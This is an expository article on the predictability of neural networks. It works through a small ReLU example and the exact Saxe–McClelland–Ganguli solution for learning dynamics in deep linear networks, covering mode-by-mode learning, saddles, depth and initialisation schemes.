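# Why the behaviour of neural networks is hard to predict: exact theory of linear networks, nonlinear neurons and the need for experiment

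## What it means to predict a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of one simple unit. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs another list, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. The function depends on adjustable constants called weights. In almost every case, an automatic procedure called training sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the outputs match a collection of examples. Image recognition, the programs that beat champions at Go, and large language models all use networks trained this way.

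In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write that a network that can learn to recognise objects takes under 100 lines of code, all of which its developers know. Training then sets millions of weights. Anyone can inspect every weight, but neither author could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. Whether a better explanation is possible depends a good deal on what one wants to know about the network, and a very small example shows why.

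### A network written out in full

The unit, called a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results (usually with one further constant, the bias, left out here) and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. With one input x, a middle layer of two neurons and one output, the whole network is

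f(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

The four weights are w₁ and w₂, which lead into the middle neurons, and v₁ and v₂, which lead out of them. The activation function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose the network is to double its input, and the training data consist of two examples, an input of 1 with target 2 and an input of 2 with target 4. The starting weights are normally random, but here they are w₁ = 1, v₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and v₂ = 0.5. For the input 1, the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0, because its weighted input, −1, is negative. The network's output is therefore 1. For the input 2, the output is 2. The errors (output minus target) are −1 and −2. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does. Here it is the average squared error, (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5.

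Gradient descent lowers the loss by working out its slope with respect to each weight and moving that weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The number η is the learning rate, or step size. The slope for v₁ is the sum over both examples of the error times the change in output per unit of v₁, which is (−1)(1) + (−2)(2) = −5. (The 2 from differentiating a square cancels the 2 from averaging over two examples.) The slope for w₁ is also −5. The slopes for w₂ and v₂ are zero because the second neuron is off on both examples, so a small change in its weights doesn't change the output. With η = 0.05, both w₁ and v₁ rise by 0.25.

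| Step | w₁ | v₁ | w₂ | v₂ | f(1) | f(2) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.563 | 3.125 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 1.387 | 1.387 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.923 | 3.846 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 1.413 | 1.413 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 3.995 | 0.00001 |

Developers also hold back some examples from training, called test data, to see how the network does on new inputs. On the test input 3, this network gives 5.99, close to the correct 6. On −1 it gives 0.5, where doubling would give −2. Only the second neuron responds to negative inputs, and training has not changed its weights.

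Real networks differ from this one mostly in size. The tutorial *The Physics of Machine Learning* (2021) uses the same ingredients (ReLU, squared error, and slopes from the chain rule of calculus) to code a network that reads handwritten digits. The network has a middle layer of 100 neurons, and the data consist of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. With 784 pixels per image and ten possible digits, the network already has 79,400 weights.

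### What the author chooses and what training chooses

An ordinary program can do the same job with the single line "return 2 * x". The programmer chose the operation, and anyone who reads the line can see that it will work for −1 or a million.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what the designer of a network chooses: the architecture (how many layers, how connected, with what activation), the data, the task as expressed by the loss, and the learning rule together with the starting weights. All four are explicit, and they attribute the difficulty of prediction to complexity rather than opacity, because these ingredients interact through equations in which every weight affects how the others change. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes what developers do and do not design: "We design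 the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a trained network's weights can be translated into a short program that people could read. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. Recognising everyday objects may be even harder to summarise, because so much of it depends on facts about the world that do not follow from any compact principle, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. If the weights store such facts, a faithful description of the weights has to be long. Lillicrap and Kording present this as an argument from plausibility, and they allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Their test for such a language is whether people could use it to construct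 a good network directly, without training.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) ran something close to that trial in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They asked GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, to write out the weights of small networks in a single reply, without running any code. Its networks for the video game Breakout play well, and about 4% of their weights are non-zero. Two language models independently translated one of these networks back into ordinary Python that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions tested. A network written this way is more or less a program, and about as predictable as one. Astra did much worse on handwritten digits. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy on the test images, compared with 96.7% for a network of the same shape trained on 60,000 examples and 82% for simply comparing each image with the average picture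 of each digit. These results are preliminary, from a three-day effort with three runs per task, but they suggest that weights in themselves don't prevent prediction. The difficulty comes with tasks for which nobody has a program to write down, which are the tasks people train networks for.

### Four questions

One question about a network is **whether training converges**, meaning whether the loss settles at a low value. The small network above converges at η = 0.05. At η = 0.3, the first step moves w₁ to 2.5 and the second moves it to about −13.4, where the first neuron is off on both examples as well. Every slope is then zero, so the loss stays at 10. The loss of a large network is non-convex. Its surface over the weights can have many valleys and flat places, so in theory going downhill may not lead to a good solution. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) note in *Neural networks* that,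 in practice, simple gradient methods nonetheless tend to reach solutions that work well on new data.

**How long training takes** is a separate question from where it ends. In the table, the loss fell below 0.0001 in three steps. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the same network ends in the same place but takes dozens of steps.

One can also try to predict **which function results** from training. Two examples cannot single out one function, and even two billion would not be enough. If v₂ had started at −2 instead of 0.5, training would have gone through exactly the same steps, with the same losses, but the final network would have doubled every number, including negative ones. The difference between the two outcomes comes entirely from the starting weights. These are usually random, so there may be no single function to predict until someone fixes the random numbers too. In *What’s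 Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram trains small networks repeatedly on one target function and gets a different network, with a different loss curve, each time.

Most users care about **how the function behaves on new inputs**. In principle, this follows from knowing the function, but a reader can learn very little from a formula with a billion constants until someone computes its values. One can also sometimes forecast average performance without knowing which function training will find. The usual measure is the generalisation error, which Gabrié and colleagues define as the expected error on a previously unseen item. It is an average over items from the same source as the training data. If that source supplies only positive numbers, the small network has a generalisation error close to zero but still gives the wrong output for −1.

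### Four ways to answer

One can **solve the equations**. In the small network, w₁ and v₁ start equal and receive equal updates, so a single number w describes both, and the slope is 5w(w² − 2). The slope is zero at w = √2, where the network doubles positive inputs exactly. One can find this resting point without a training run. Simon and colleagues include deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function between them, among the larger systems that can be solved. The solutions usually assume convenient data and starting weights, as well as gradient flow, the idealised limit of infinitely small steps. A solution gives more information than any other method, but only for systems simple enough to solve.

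One can **prove a bound** or some other guarantee. In the small network, for example, if every training input is positive and w₂ starts negative, then w₂ and v₂ never change, whatever the targets, the learning rate or the number of steps. We therefore know before training that the second neuron's response to negative numbers will stay as the starting weights set it. A theorem is strong because it covers every case that meets its conditions, but this is often a weakness too, because a limit loose enough to hold in the worst case may be almost no help in predicting the usual one. Simon and colleagues observe that networks train and generalise better than classical guarantees can explain, and they favour research that aims to predict average behaviour accurately.

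One can **run the training and measure**. Neural networks are unusually easy to study this way, because the experimenter can record every weight, slope and output at every step and repeat the run with one thing changed. One can also **extrapolate from smaller runs** by training a series of small networks, fitting a curve to their losses and using it to estimate the loss of a network too expensive to train more than once. Fitted formulas that relate loss to a model's size, data or computing budget are called scaling laws. Fitting them requires no theory of why the curve has its shape, but the fit alone can't show where the curve will stop holding.

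### Why running the program is a weak kind of prediction

One can always find out what a network will do by running its code. Stephen Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, explains that any system can be simulated one step at a time, but that physical theory is mostly a search for shorter calculations that reach the outcome without going through the steps. For example, an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead without following the Moon through every second in between. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible when no such shortcut exists. A faster computer does not make such a system reducible, as MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* points out, because the number of steps stays the same.

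A training run is a forecast of this weak sort, because it takes as much computation as the event it describes and gives the answer only when the event is over. It does predict what a repeat with the same code, data and random numbers would do, which is useful, but the first run still has to be done. Running the finished network is limited in the same way, since each run reveals the output only for that input. A tester could try the small network on a thousand positive numbers and find every answer right to within a fraction of a per cent, yet learn nothing about its answer for −1.

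None of this proves that training has no shortcuts. Wolfram's 1985 argument is firm for systems that can act as general-purpose computers, but a conjecture for most others. His later essay extends the claim to machine learning on the evidence of deliberately minimal models. Even an irreducible system can have predictable aggregates, though not necessarily interesting ones. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld examined the 256 simplest cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that all update by one fixed rule. For 240 of them, they found a coarser automaton that correctly tracks blocks of cells while ignoring the detail inside. One of the 240 was rule 110, which can emulate any computer and is therefore irreducible. But the only easily predictable version of rule 110 they found was a trivial one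 that goes blank after one step. For networks, a theory might predict aggregates such as the average loss without predicting individual weights.

### The singular value decomposition

The best-developed shortcut for networks uses the singular value decomposition, a tool from linear algebra. The weights between two layers form a matrix, a table with one row for each neuron and one column for each input. Multiplying the matrix by a list of inputs gives every neuron's weighted sum. Each input generally affects every output, which makes the matrix hard to interpret. The singular value decomposition separates these effects by describing the inputs and outputs along new directions. For any matrix, it finds input directions at right angles to one another that the matrix sends to output directions also at right angles to one another, stretching or shrinking each by a factor called a singular value.

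Take the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (−1, −2). It sends the input (1, 0) to (2, −1), and no pattern is apparent. But it sends (1, 1) to (3, −3), which is 3 times (1, −1), and it sends (1, −1) to (1, 1), with no change of length. Those two pairs are the whole decomposition:

- input direction (1, 1), output direction (1, −1), singular value 3
- input direction (1, −1), output direction (1, 1), singular value 1

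(Strictly, each direction should have length one, which means dividing its entries by √2, but this doesn't change the singular values.) Any other input is a mixture of these two directions. The input (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so its output is half of (3, −3) plus half of (1, 1), which is (2, −1), as found above.

The same matrix can summarise a set of training data. Suppose the input (1, 0) has the target (2, −1) and the input (0, 1) has the target (1, −2). Multiplying each target, written as a column, by its input, written as a row, and adding the two resulting matrices gives M, the input-output correlation matrix. Each pairing of an input direction with an output direction is a mode of the data, and its singular value s is its strength. In the strong mode here, the two outputs move in opposite directions when the two inputs rise together, while in the weak mode a difference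 between the inputs moves both outputs the same way.

In a deep linear network, how each weight changes during training depends on the other weights, so the training equations are coupled. Simon and colleagues report that, with suitable data and starting weights, these equations separate into one independent equation for each mode, and the network learns the strongest mode first.

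## The exact solution for a two-layer linear network

Without activation functions, a network of any depth can compute only what a single matrix could, because its weight matrices multiply together into one. It can still learn differently from a single-layer network. Saxe, in *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, gives this as the reason for studying such networks: a two-layer linear network and a single-layer one can represent exactly the same functions, so any difference in how they learn must come from depth.

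*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives a formula for the whole course of training in the two-layer case. Given the data, the starting weights and a time, the formula gives the network's function at that time without computing the training steps in between. It works only under certain conditions, and the derivation shows where each one is needed.

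### The training equations

The network has two weight matrices, W₁ from the inputs to a hidden layer and W₂ from the hidden layer to the outputs, so an input x gives the output W₂W₁x. Take the loss to be half the squared error, added up over the training examples. One step of gradient descent then changes the weights as follows:

change in W₁ = η W₂ᵀ (M − W₂W₁K)

change in W₂ = η (M − W₂W₁K) W₁ᵀ

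The superscript T means that the matrix's rows become its columns. M is the input-output correlation matrix, as before. K is the input correlation matrix, built the same way but with each input in place of its target. The expression in brackets is the difference between the correlations in the data and those the network currently produces. It is zero when no linear function could fit the data better.

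Training depends on the data only through M and K, so two data sets with the same M and K lead to identical training, even if one has four examples and the other four million.

If the learning rate η is small, one can replace the steps by smooth motion, which is gradient flow:

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ (M − W₂W₁K)

τ dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁K) W₁ᵀ

Here t counts steps and τ is 1/η, so halving the learning rate doubles the time everything takes and has no other effect.

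These equations are hard to solve because they are nonlinear in the weights, even though the network's output is linear in its input. Multiplying out the first equation gives the term W₂ᵀW₂W₁K, so the rate at which each weight in W₁ changes depends on products of three weights. A single-layer network with weight matrix W has the simpler equation τ dW/dt = M − WK, which is linear in W and can be solved with standard calculus.

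### Separating the modes

Saxe and colleagues first assume that the inputs are whitened, which means that K is the identity matrix. The inputs are then uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions. Whitening is a common way to prepare data, and the earlier example with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) already satisfies the assumption. With K fixed, the data affect training only through M.

The singular value decomposition writes M as USVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and S has the strengths of the modes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One can describe the weights along these same directions by writing W₁ = AVᵀ and W₂ = UB. U and V then cancel, leaving

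τ dA/dt = Bᵀ (S − BA)

τ dB/dt = (S − BA) Aᵀ

Nothing about the network has changed except the description. Each mode i now has two lists of numbers, one entry per hidden neuron. The list aᵢ, a column of A, holds the weights from the mode's input direction into the hidden layer. The list bᵢ, a row of B, holds the weights from the hidden layer to its output direction. Their dot product aᵢ·bᵢ measures how strongly the network connects the two directions, and it ought to end up equal to the strength sᵢ. The product aᵢ·bⱼ, for two different modes, measures how much of one mode's input leaks into the other's output, and it ought to end up at zero. Apart from a constant that training can't affect, the loss is exactly the sum of these two kinds of error:

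loss = ½ Σᵢ (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ)² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ (aᵢ·bⱼ)²

The equation for aᵢ has a matching pair of terms:

τ daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) bᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (aᵢ·bⱼ) bⱼ

While the connection is still too weak, the first term pushes aᵢ in the direction of bᵢ, and the equation for bᵢ pushes bᵢ towards aᵢ. The two lists line up and grow together, which Saxe and colleagues call cooperation. The remaining terms push aᵢ away from the b of every other mode until it is at right angles to each of them. This competition makes the equations hard to solve from an arbitrary start.

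We can avoid this competition by choosing starting weights that give each mode its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to all the others, with both aᵢ and bᵢ pointing along it. (The simplest arrangement is one hidden neuron per mode.) Every leak aᵢ·bⱼ is then zero, so the competition terms vanish. The remaining term lengthens or shortens the lists without turning them, so the leaks stay at zero throughout training and each mode evolves independently.

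Setting up these starting weights requires decomposing M, which already gives the function that training will end with, USVᵀ, so nobody would train a network this way in practice. The solution is interesting because it shows the path training takes to that function, but this interest depends on ordinary small random weights taking nearly the same path. There is some reason to expect that they do, because competition drives the leaks towards zero.

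### One mode on its own

With its direction fixed, a mode needs only two numbers, the length a of its first list and the length b of its second. They follow

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each layer grows at a rate proportional to the size of the other, so when both are small, both grow slowly, however large the error is. The point a = b = 0 is a saddle, where the gradient is zero and neither layer grows, although the loss can still fall in some direction. A single-layer network does not have this slow start, because its weights change fastest when the error is largest.

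The quantity a² − b² never changes during training. Its rate of change is 2a(da/dt) − 2b(db/dt), and substituting the two equations gives 2ab(s − ab)/τ − 2ab(s − ab)/τ = 0. Saxe and colleagues trace this to a symmetry. Doubling a and halving b does not change the product ab, so it does not change the loss. Training therefore moves a and b along a fixed hyperbola until their product reaches s. The one exception is when a and b start equal in size and opposite in sign, in which case they shrink into the saddle and stay there.

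Small random weights give the two lists roughly equal lengths, so a² − b² starts near zero and remains there. Taking a = b exactly, the strength u = ab of the learned connection obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The small ReLU network from earlier also followed an equation of this kind, because it was in effect a linear network with one mode while its first neuron stayed on.

To solve the equation, look at the ratio of what the network has learned to what remains, u/(s − u). Its logarithm rises at the constant rate 2s/τ, so the ratio itself grows exponentially. Solving for u, with starting strength u₀, gives

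u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

The curve is a sigmoid, which stays flat near zero, climbs steeply and levels off at s. Going from a small strength ε to within ε of s takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). The logarithm varies slowly, so the time depends mainly on τ/s, and a mode twice as strong takes roughly half as long. If a and b start small but slightly unequal, the formula is more complicated, but the time still scales as τ/s.

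### A worked example

The matrix M from the earlier example, with rows (2, 1) and (−1, −2), has one mode of strength 3 and one of strength 1. Both start at strength 0.001, and τ = 1, so time is measured in units of 1/η steps. (With η = 0.01, t = 1 is 100 steps.) The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned, its second output for the input (1, 0) (the target is −1), and the loss. The last column shows the percentage learned by a single-layer network, which is the same for both modes.

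| t | Strength 3 | Strength 1 | Second output for (1, 0) | Loss | Single layer, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 5.00 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | −0.01 | 4.94 | 39% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | −0.17 | 3.99 | 63% |
| 1.33 | 50% | 1.4% | −0.74 | 1.61 | 74% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | −1.45 | 0.45 | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | −1.36 | 0.25 | 95% |
| 3.45 | 100% | 50% | −1.25 | 0.13 | 97% |
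| 5 | 100% | 96% | −1.02 | 0.001 | 99% |

The strong mode reaches half its final strength at t = 1.33, when the weak mode is only 1.4% of the way to its own final strength. The weak mode reaches half at t = 3.45. The loss curve for this run would be nearly flat at first, drop steeply, slow down around 0.5 (the error remaining from the weak mode) and then drop again.

Smaller starting weights would make the stages more distinct. Each thousandfold cut in the starting strength delays the strong mode by about 1.15 and the weak mode by about 3.45, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 0.73 for the strong mode and 2.2 for the weak. From a start of 0.000001, the modes reach their halfway points at 2.49 and 6.91. As the starting weights approach zero, the waits before the climbs take up almost all of the training time. During a wait, an observer could not tell from the loss alone that a drop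 was coming, but could calculate its timing from the data and the starting weights.

For the single-layer network, the solution is an exponential approach,

u(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + u₀e^(−t/τ)

In the single-layer network, the strength s sets where the curve ends but doesn't affect its speed, so both modes reach half their final strength at t = 0.69. Both take longer to reach that point in the two-layer network, but depth doesn't always slow learning. The strong mode comes within 0.001 of its final strength at t = 2.67 in the two-layer network and only at t = 8.01 in the single-layer network, because large weights in each layer speed up learning in the other towards the end.

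The output in the fourth column starts at 0 and overshoots its target of −1, reaching about −1.45 before coming back. The strong mode alone would give −1.5, and only the weak mode corrects it. Between t = 1.5 and t = 2.1, someone testing only this output would see the network getting worse while its total loss was falling. This can't happen in a single-layer network that starts near zero, because all its modes develop at the same relative rate and each output moves straight to its final value.

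### How well the formula fits real training runs

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations. Their training set had 32 orthogonal input patterns, each with a target of 1,000 features. They generated the features from a five-level binary tree whose 32 endpoints represented the patterns. Each feature had a random value at the top of the tree, which flipped with probability 0.1 along each branch, so patterns on neighbouring branches shared most of their features. The hidden layer had 32 neurons, the learning rate was 0.0005, and the starting strength in the formula was one millionth.

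For such a tree, the strengths calculated in the limit of many features are about 81 for the mode that all the patterns share, 56 for the top split of the tree, and 19 for the splits at the bottom. According to the solution, the network has half-learned these modes after roughly 225, 320 and 880 passes through the data, respectively.

The authors plotted seven of the modes, with three curves for each: one from the formula, one from a simulated linear network that started from small random weights, and one from a simulated network trained on the same task but with tanh neurons. (Tanh is an S-shaped activation function that flattens out at −1 and 1.) They also trained from 100 random starts to measure how much later than the formula predicted the simulated networks reached half-learning. They judged the formula a reasonable approximation for both the linear and the tanh networks. The 2026 review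 by Simon and colleagues still uses this comparison as its example of an exact solution that matches experiment.

The linear simulation is good evidence that the one assumption that looked artificial, that the initial weights have no leaks between modes, is a reasonable approximation. The simulation's random initial weights did have leaks, which training had to remove, yet its curves stayed close to those of a network without them.

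The tanh result is weaker evidence about nonlinear networks in general. For small inputs tanh is nearly the identity (tanh of 0.1 is 0.0997), so a tanh network with small weights begins training as an almost linear network. The task also did not require a nonlinearity, because a linear function can match any targets on 32 orthogonal inputs. The strength of each mode was measured by projecting the tanh network's input-output correlations onto the modes of the data, which ignores anything the network does outside those modes. The paper itself says that the agreement "is likely to be problem dependent", and that one should not expect the solution to stay accurate once a network enters its nonlinear regime.

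Even where the formula is exact, it predicts only the function the network computes at each moment of training. What a given hidden neuron responds to depends on the random initial weights, because any rotation of the hidden layer's directions, with both weight matrices adjusted to match, leaves the function and its course through training unchanged.

### The order in which categories are learned

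In the experiment with the tree, the strong modes separated large branches and the weak ones separated neighbours. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018; published in PNAS in 2019) used this pattern to study how children acquire categories. Psychologists had found that children generally learn to tell broad categories apart before narrow ones, often with long periods of little change between abrupt advances. Nonlinear networks had followed the same order in earlier simulations, separating animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. But those simulations couldn't show which property of the data produced this order.

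The paper's smallest example has four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, with seven features. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one feature of its own, such as flying for the canary. Leaving aside a common scale factor, the modes have these strengths:

- 2.65 for what all four items have in common
- 1.73 for animals against plants
- 1 for canary against salmon
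- 1 for oak against rose

The animal-plant mode is stronger than the modes below it because it involves two features and all four items, while each of the others involves two features and only two items. A two-layer network therefore learns it sooner, by the τ/s rule, whereas a single-layer network would learn all four modes at the same time.

Saxe and colleagues derived the strengths for any regular tree in which features pass down and occasionally flip, to show that the order doesn't depend on a hand-picked example. The strength falls with every level, so the network always learns broad distinctions before fine ones. If each branch splits into many, the time to learn a level is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of branches at that level, divided by how much more similar items become when their common ancestor is one level further down. If branches split into the same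 number at every level, the time grows exponentially from level to level.

They also found the overshoot from the worked example, which they call an illusory correlation. One case is the network's prediction that a salmon can fly. Once learned, what all items have in common adds 0.25 to this prediction, and the animal-plant mode adds another 0.25 because one of the two animals flies. The canary-salmon mode subtracts 0.5, which brings the total to the correct value of zero, but the network learns that mode later, so the prediction first climbs towards one half. They compare this with children who say that worms have bones, though nobody has taught them that.

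The network learns stronger distinctions first, and breadth matters only through its effect on strength. Saxe and colleagues constructed other data in which lower-level categories are so unlike one another that their similarity is negative. In those data, the narrower distinctions are stronger, so the network learns them first. The theory therefore does not predict that learners always go from broad to narrow, and applying it requires measuring the similarities in the actual data.

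Some categories are too weak to be learned at all. The paper treats a category as a block of items that tend to share a block of features, hidden in a larger table of random ones. Whether the network can find it depends on a single number:

C = SNR × (items in the category × features in the category) / √(all items × all features)

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more often the features occur inside the block than outside it. If C is 1 or less, the network learns nothing about the category, however long it trains, because the data set this limit. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features with an SNR of 1, C is 1.26 for a category of 40 items and 40 features, but only 0.71 for a category of 30 items and 30 features.

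As an account of how children learn, the theory is only qualitative. It shows that error correction in a layered network is enough to produce the broad-to-narrow order, the sudden advances and the passing false beliefs, with no special mechanism for any of them. It does not show that children learn this way, and the authors say that a linear model can capture only a small part of what people know about categories. The theory makes a stronger claim about networks, because the order and timing can be calculated from the training data without training the network.

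### What the solution assumes

Anyone who wants to apply the formula to a network can go through the following list.

- The network has two weight matrices and no activation function, and its loss is the squared error. Deeper linear networks have similar equations but different curves.
- The inputs are whitened. The 2013 paper relaxes this slightly, allowing some input directions to vary more than others provided they are the input directions of the modes. As *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* points out, such differences change the strength at which each mode settles but not the rate at which a two-layer network learns it.
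- The learning rate is far below 1/s for the strongest mode, which in the worked example means far below one third. Otherwise the steps are too coarse for gradient flow to describe them.
- The training data stay the same throughout, and the weights hardly change from one example to the next, so that each example acts only through its share of the total.
- The hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are modes. A narrower one ends up with only the strongest modes, as many as it has neurons. With a single hidden neuron, the network in the worked example would learn the mode of strength 3 and never the other.
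- The starting weights are decoupled, so that no mode's input leaks into another mode's output.
- The starting weights are balanced, with a equal to b in every mode. The 2013 paper also solves the unbalanced case.
- The starting strengths are above zero. They must also be small if the weights are random, since only then are decoupling and balance roughly true. A network that already holds substantial knowledge when training begins, from an earlier task for instance, can behave very differently.

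## Starting weights, depth and noise in linear networks

Most of the conditions on that list concern the starting weights. The shape of the loss surface does not depend on those weights, and for linear networks it is simple enough to describe completely.

### The loss surface

Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that a linear network with one hidden layer and squared error has no false minima, which are local minima where the loss is higher than the lowest possible. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, survey later proofs that extend this to any number of layers. Every point where the gradient is zero is either a global minimum or a saddle.

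With whitened inputs one can list these points. At each of them, the network has learned some modes completely and the others not at all. The earlier example, with modes of strength 3 and 1, has four possibilities. (The rank of a matrix is its number of non-zero singular values, so here it counts the modes learned.)

| Modes learned | Rank | Loss | Type of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 5 | Saddle |
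| Strength 1 only | 1 | 4.5 | Saddle |
| Strength 3 only | 1 | 0.5 | Saddle |
| Both | 2 | 0 | Global minimum |

Each row stands for infinitely many settings of the weights, since doubling one layer's weights and halving the other's leaves the network's output unchanged. If the hidden layer has only one neuron, the network cannot represent the last row's solution, and the third row becomes the global minimum. The second row is still a saddle, because the neuron can turn gradually from the weak mode to the strong one while the loss steadily falls.

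Training can take a long time even when there are no false minima. Near the all-zero saddle, the loss of one mode in a two-layer network is about s²/2 − s·ab, which falls in proportion to the square of the distance from the saddle. Such a saddle is called strict, and gradient methods from a random start almost surely avoid getting stuck there. With three layers, the term that lowers the loss is s·abc, which scales with the cube of the distance, so the surface is much flatter and the saddle is not strict. Wendin and Altafini point out that the guarantee for strict saddles need not hold for non-strict ones, and that non-strict saddles often produce plateaus long enough for someone to stop training too early.

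### Training from small weights

In the worked example, training started near the first row of the table, lingered near the third and ended at the fourth. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjecture that linear networks of any depth train this way if their weights start small enough. Gradient descent would pass close to one saddle after another, each of higher rank than the last, and stop at the first rank that fits the data.

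How small the starting weights must be depends on the network's width w. Jacot and colleagues set the variance of the starting weights to w^(−γ) and let w grow. If γ is below 1, training starts very close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, and it is lazy. If γ is above 1, training starts close to a saddle and far from any minimum. The conjecture concerns the case in which γ goes to infinity. Jacot and colleagues prove it for the path between the first two saddles and support the rest with numerical experiments.

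*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) recounts that researchers first saw this stepwise learning in diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own chain of weights. A diagonal network learns to use one input at a time and ends up using only a few. A fully connected network instead learns one mode at a time and ends up with a low-rank matrix.

### Adding layers

Let D be the number of weight matrices. Saxe and colleagues extended their 2013 solution to any D by again giving each mode its own path through the network. If the mode has the same weight a in every layer, its total strength is u = a^D. The slope for one layer is the error multiplied by the weights of all the other layers, so

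τ da/dt = a^(D−1) (s − u)

and therefore

τ du/dt = D u^(2−2/D) (s − u)

With D = 1, this equation gives the exponential approach of a single-layer network, and with D = 2 it gives the sigmoid. As D grows, the exponent rises towards 2, which makes a weak connection grow more slowly and a strong one faster. The table shows how long each mode of the worked example takes to reach half its final strength from each of two starting strengths.

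| Weight matrices | Strength 3, start 0.001 | Strength 1, start 0.001 | Strength 3, start 0.000001 | Strength 1, start 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 2.49 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 9.14 | 33.1 | 99.1 |

The thousandfold smaller start adds a fixed delay with two matrices but makes the wait more than ten times as long with three. The weak mode's climb from 10% to 90% takes about the same time in both cases, 2.2 units with two matrices and 2.0 with three.

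The equation assumes gradient flow, in which training steps are infinitely small. Under this assumption, at a fixed learning rate, the factor D makes the number of training steps shrink to zero as the network becomes infinitely deep. Real steps have a finite size, and Saxe and colleagues estimate that for large D the best learning rate falls as 1/(Ds²), which cancels the speed-up. Training time therefore stays finite, and an infinitely deep network needs more steps than a two-layer one, but only by an amount of order s/u₀, where u₀ is the starting strength.

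They tested this on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with linear networks of 3 to 100 layers of neurons (2 to 99 weight matrices) and 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer. Every mode started decoupled, at strength 0.001. For each depth they tried twenty learning rates and kept the one that brought the training error below a fixed threshold in the fewest steps. That number of steps levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the depth, as the theory had predicted. The running time still grew, because each step takes more computation in a deeper network.

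### Orthogonal and Gaussian starting weights

Since the extra time is of order s/u₀, a deep network trains quickly only if its modes start at a substantial strength. The decoupled start used in the test could provide this, but it requires knowing the solution in advance. The usual random start draws each weight independently, for instance from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/N for layers of N neurons. This keeps the length of a signal the same on average as it passes through the layers. Even so, deeper networks started this way took longer to train on MNIST.

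When Saxe and colleagues used random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a signal without changing its length, training time did not grow with depth. Suitably scaled Gaussian matrices also preserve length on average, but individual products vary widely. In a chain of ten layers with one neuron each and weights drawn from a Gaussian of variance 1, the square of the weights' product averages 1, but the product's typical size (its geometric mean) is about 0.002, because rare large products raise the average. In wide layers, the amount of stretching varies in the same way between directions. Saxe and colleagues computed the singular values of products of random 1,000-by-1,000 Gaussian matrices and found that, as the number of matrices grew, most singular values came close to zero while a few became very large. Errors passed back through such a product reach the early layers only along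 a few directions. A product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so all its singular values are exactly 1.

The advantage was modest at about six layers, a typical depth for large networks in 2013, and grew with depth. This experimental result has a convincing explanation, but it is not a theorem, because random orthogonal weights are not aligned with the modes of the data and so do not meet the conditions of the depth equation. A disadvantage is that orthogonal weights start with strength 1 in every direction, far from the all-zero saddle, so one cannot expect the stepwise rise in rank that small weights produce.

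### Balanced and unbalanced layers

The two-layer solution also assumed that a and b start equal. Its conserved quantity, a² − b², is one part of a larger one. Under gradient flow, the whole matrix

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ

keeps its starting value throughout training. The weights are balanced if this matrix is zero, as it nearly is for small random weights.

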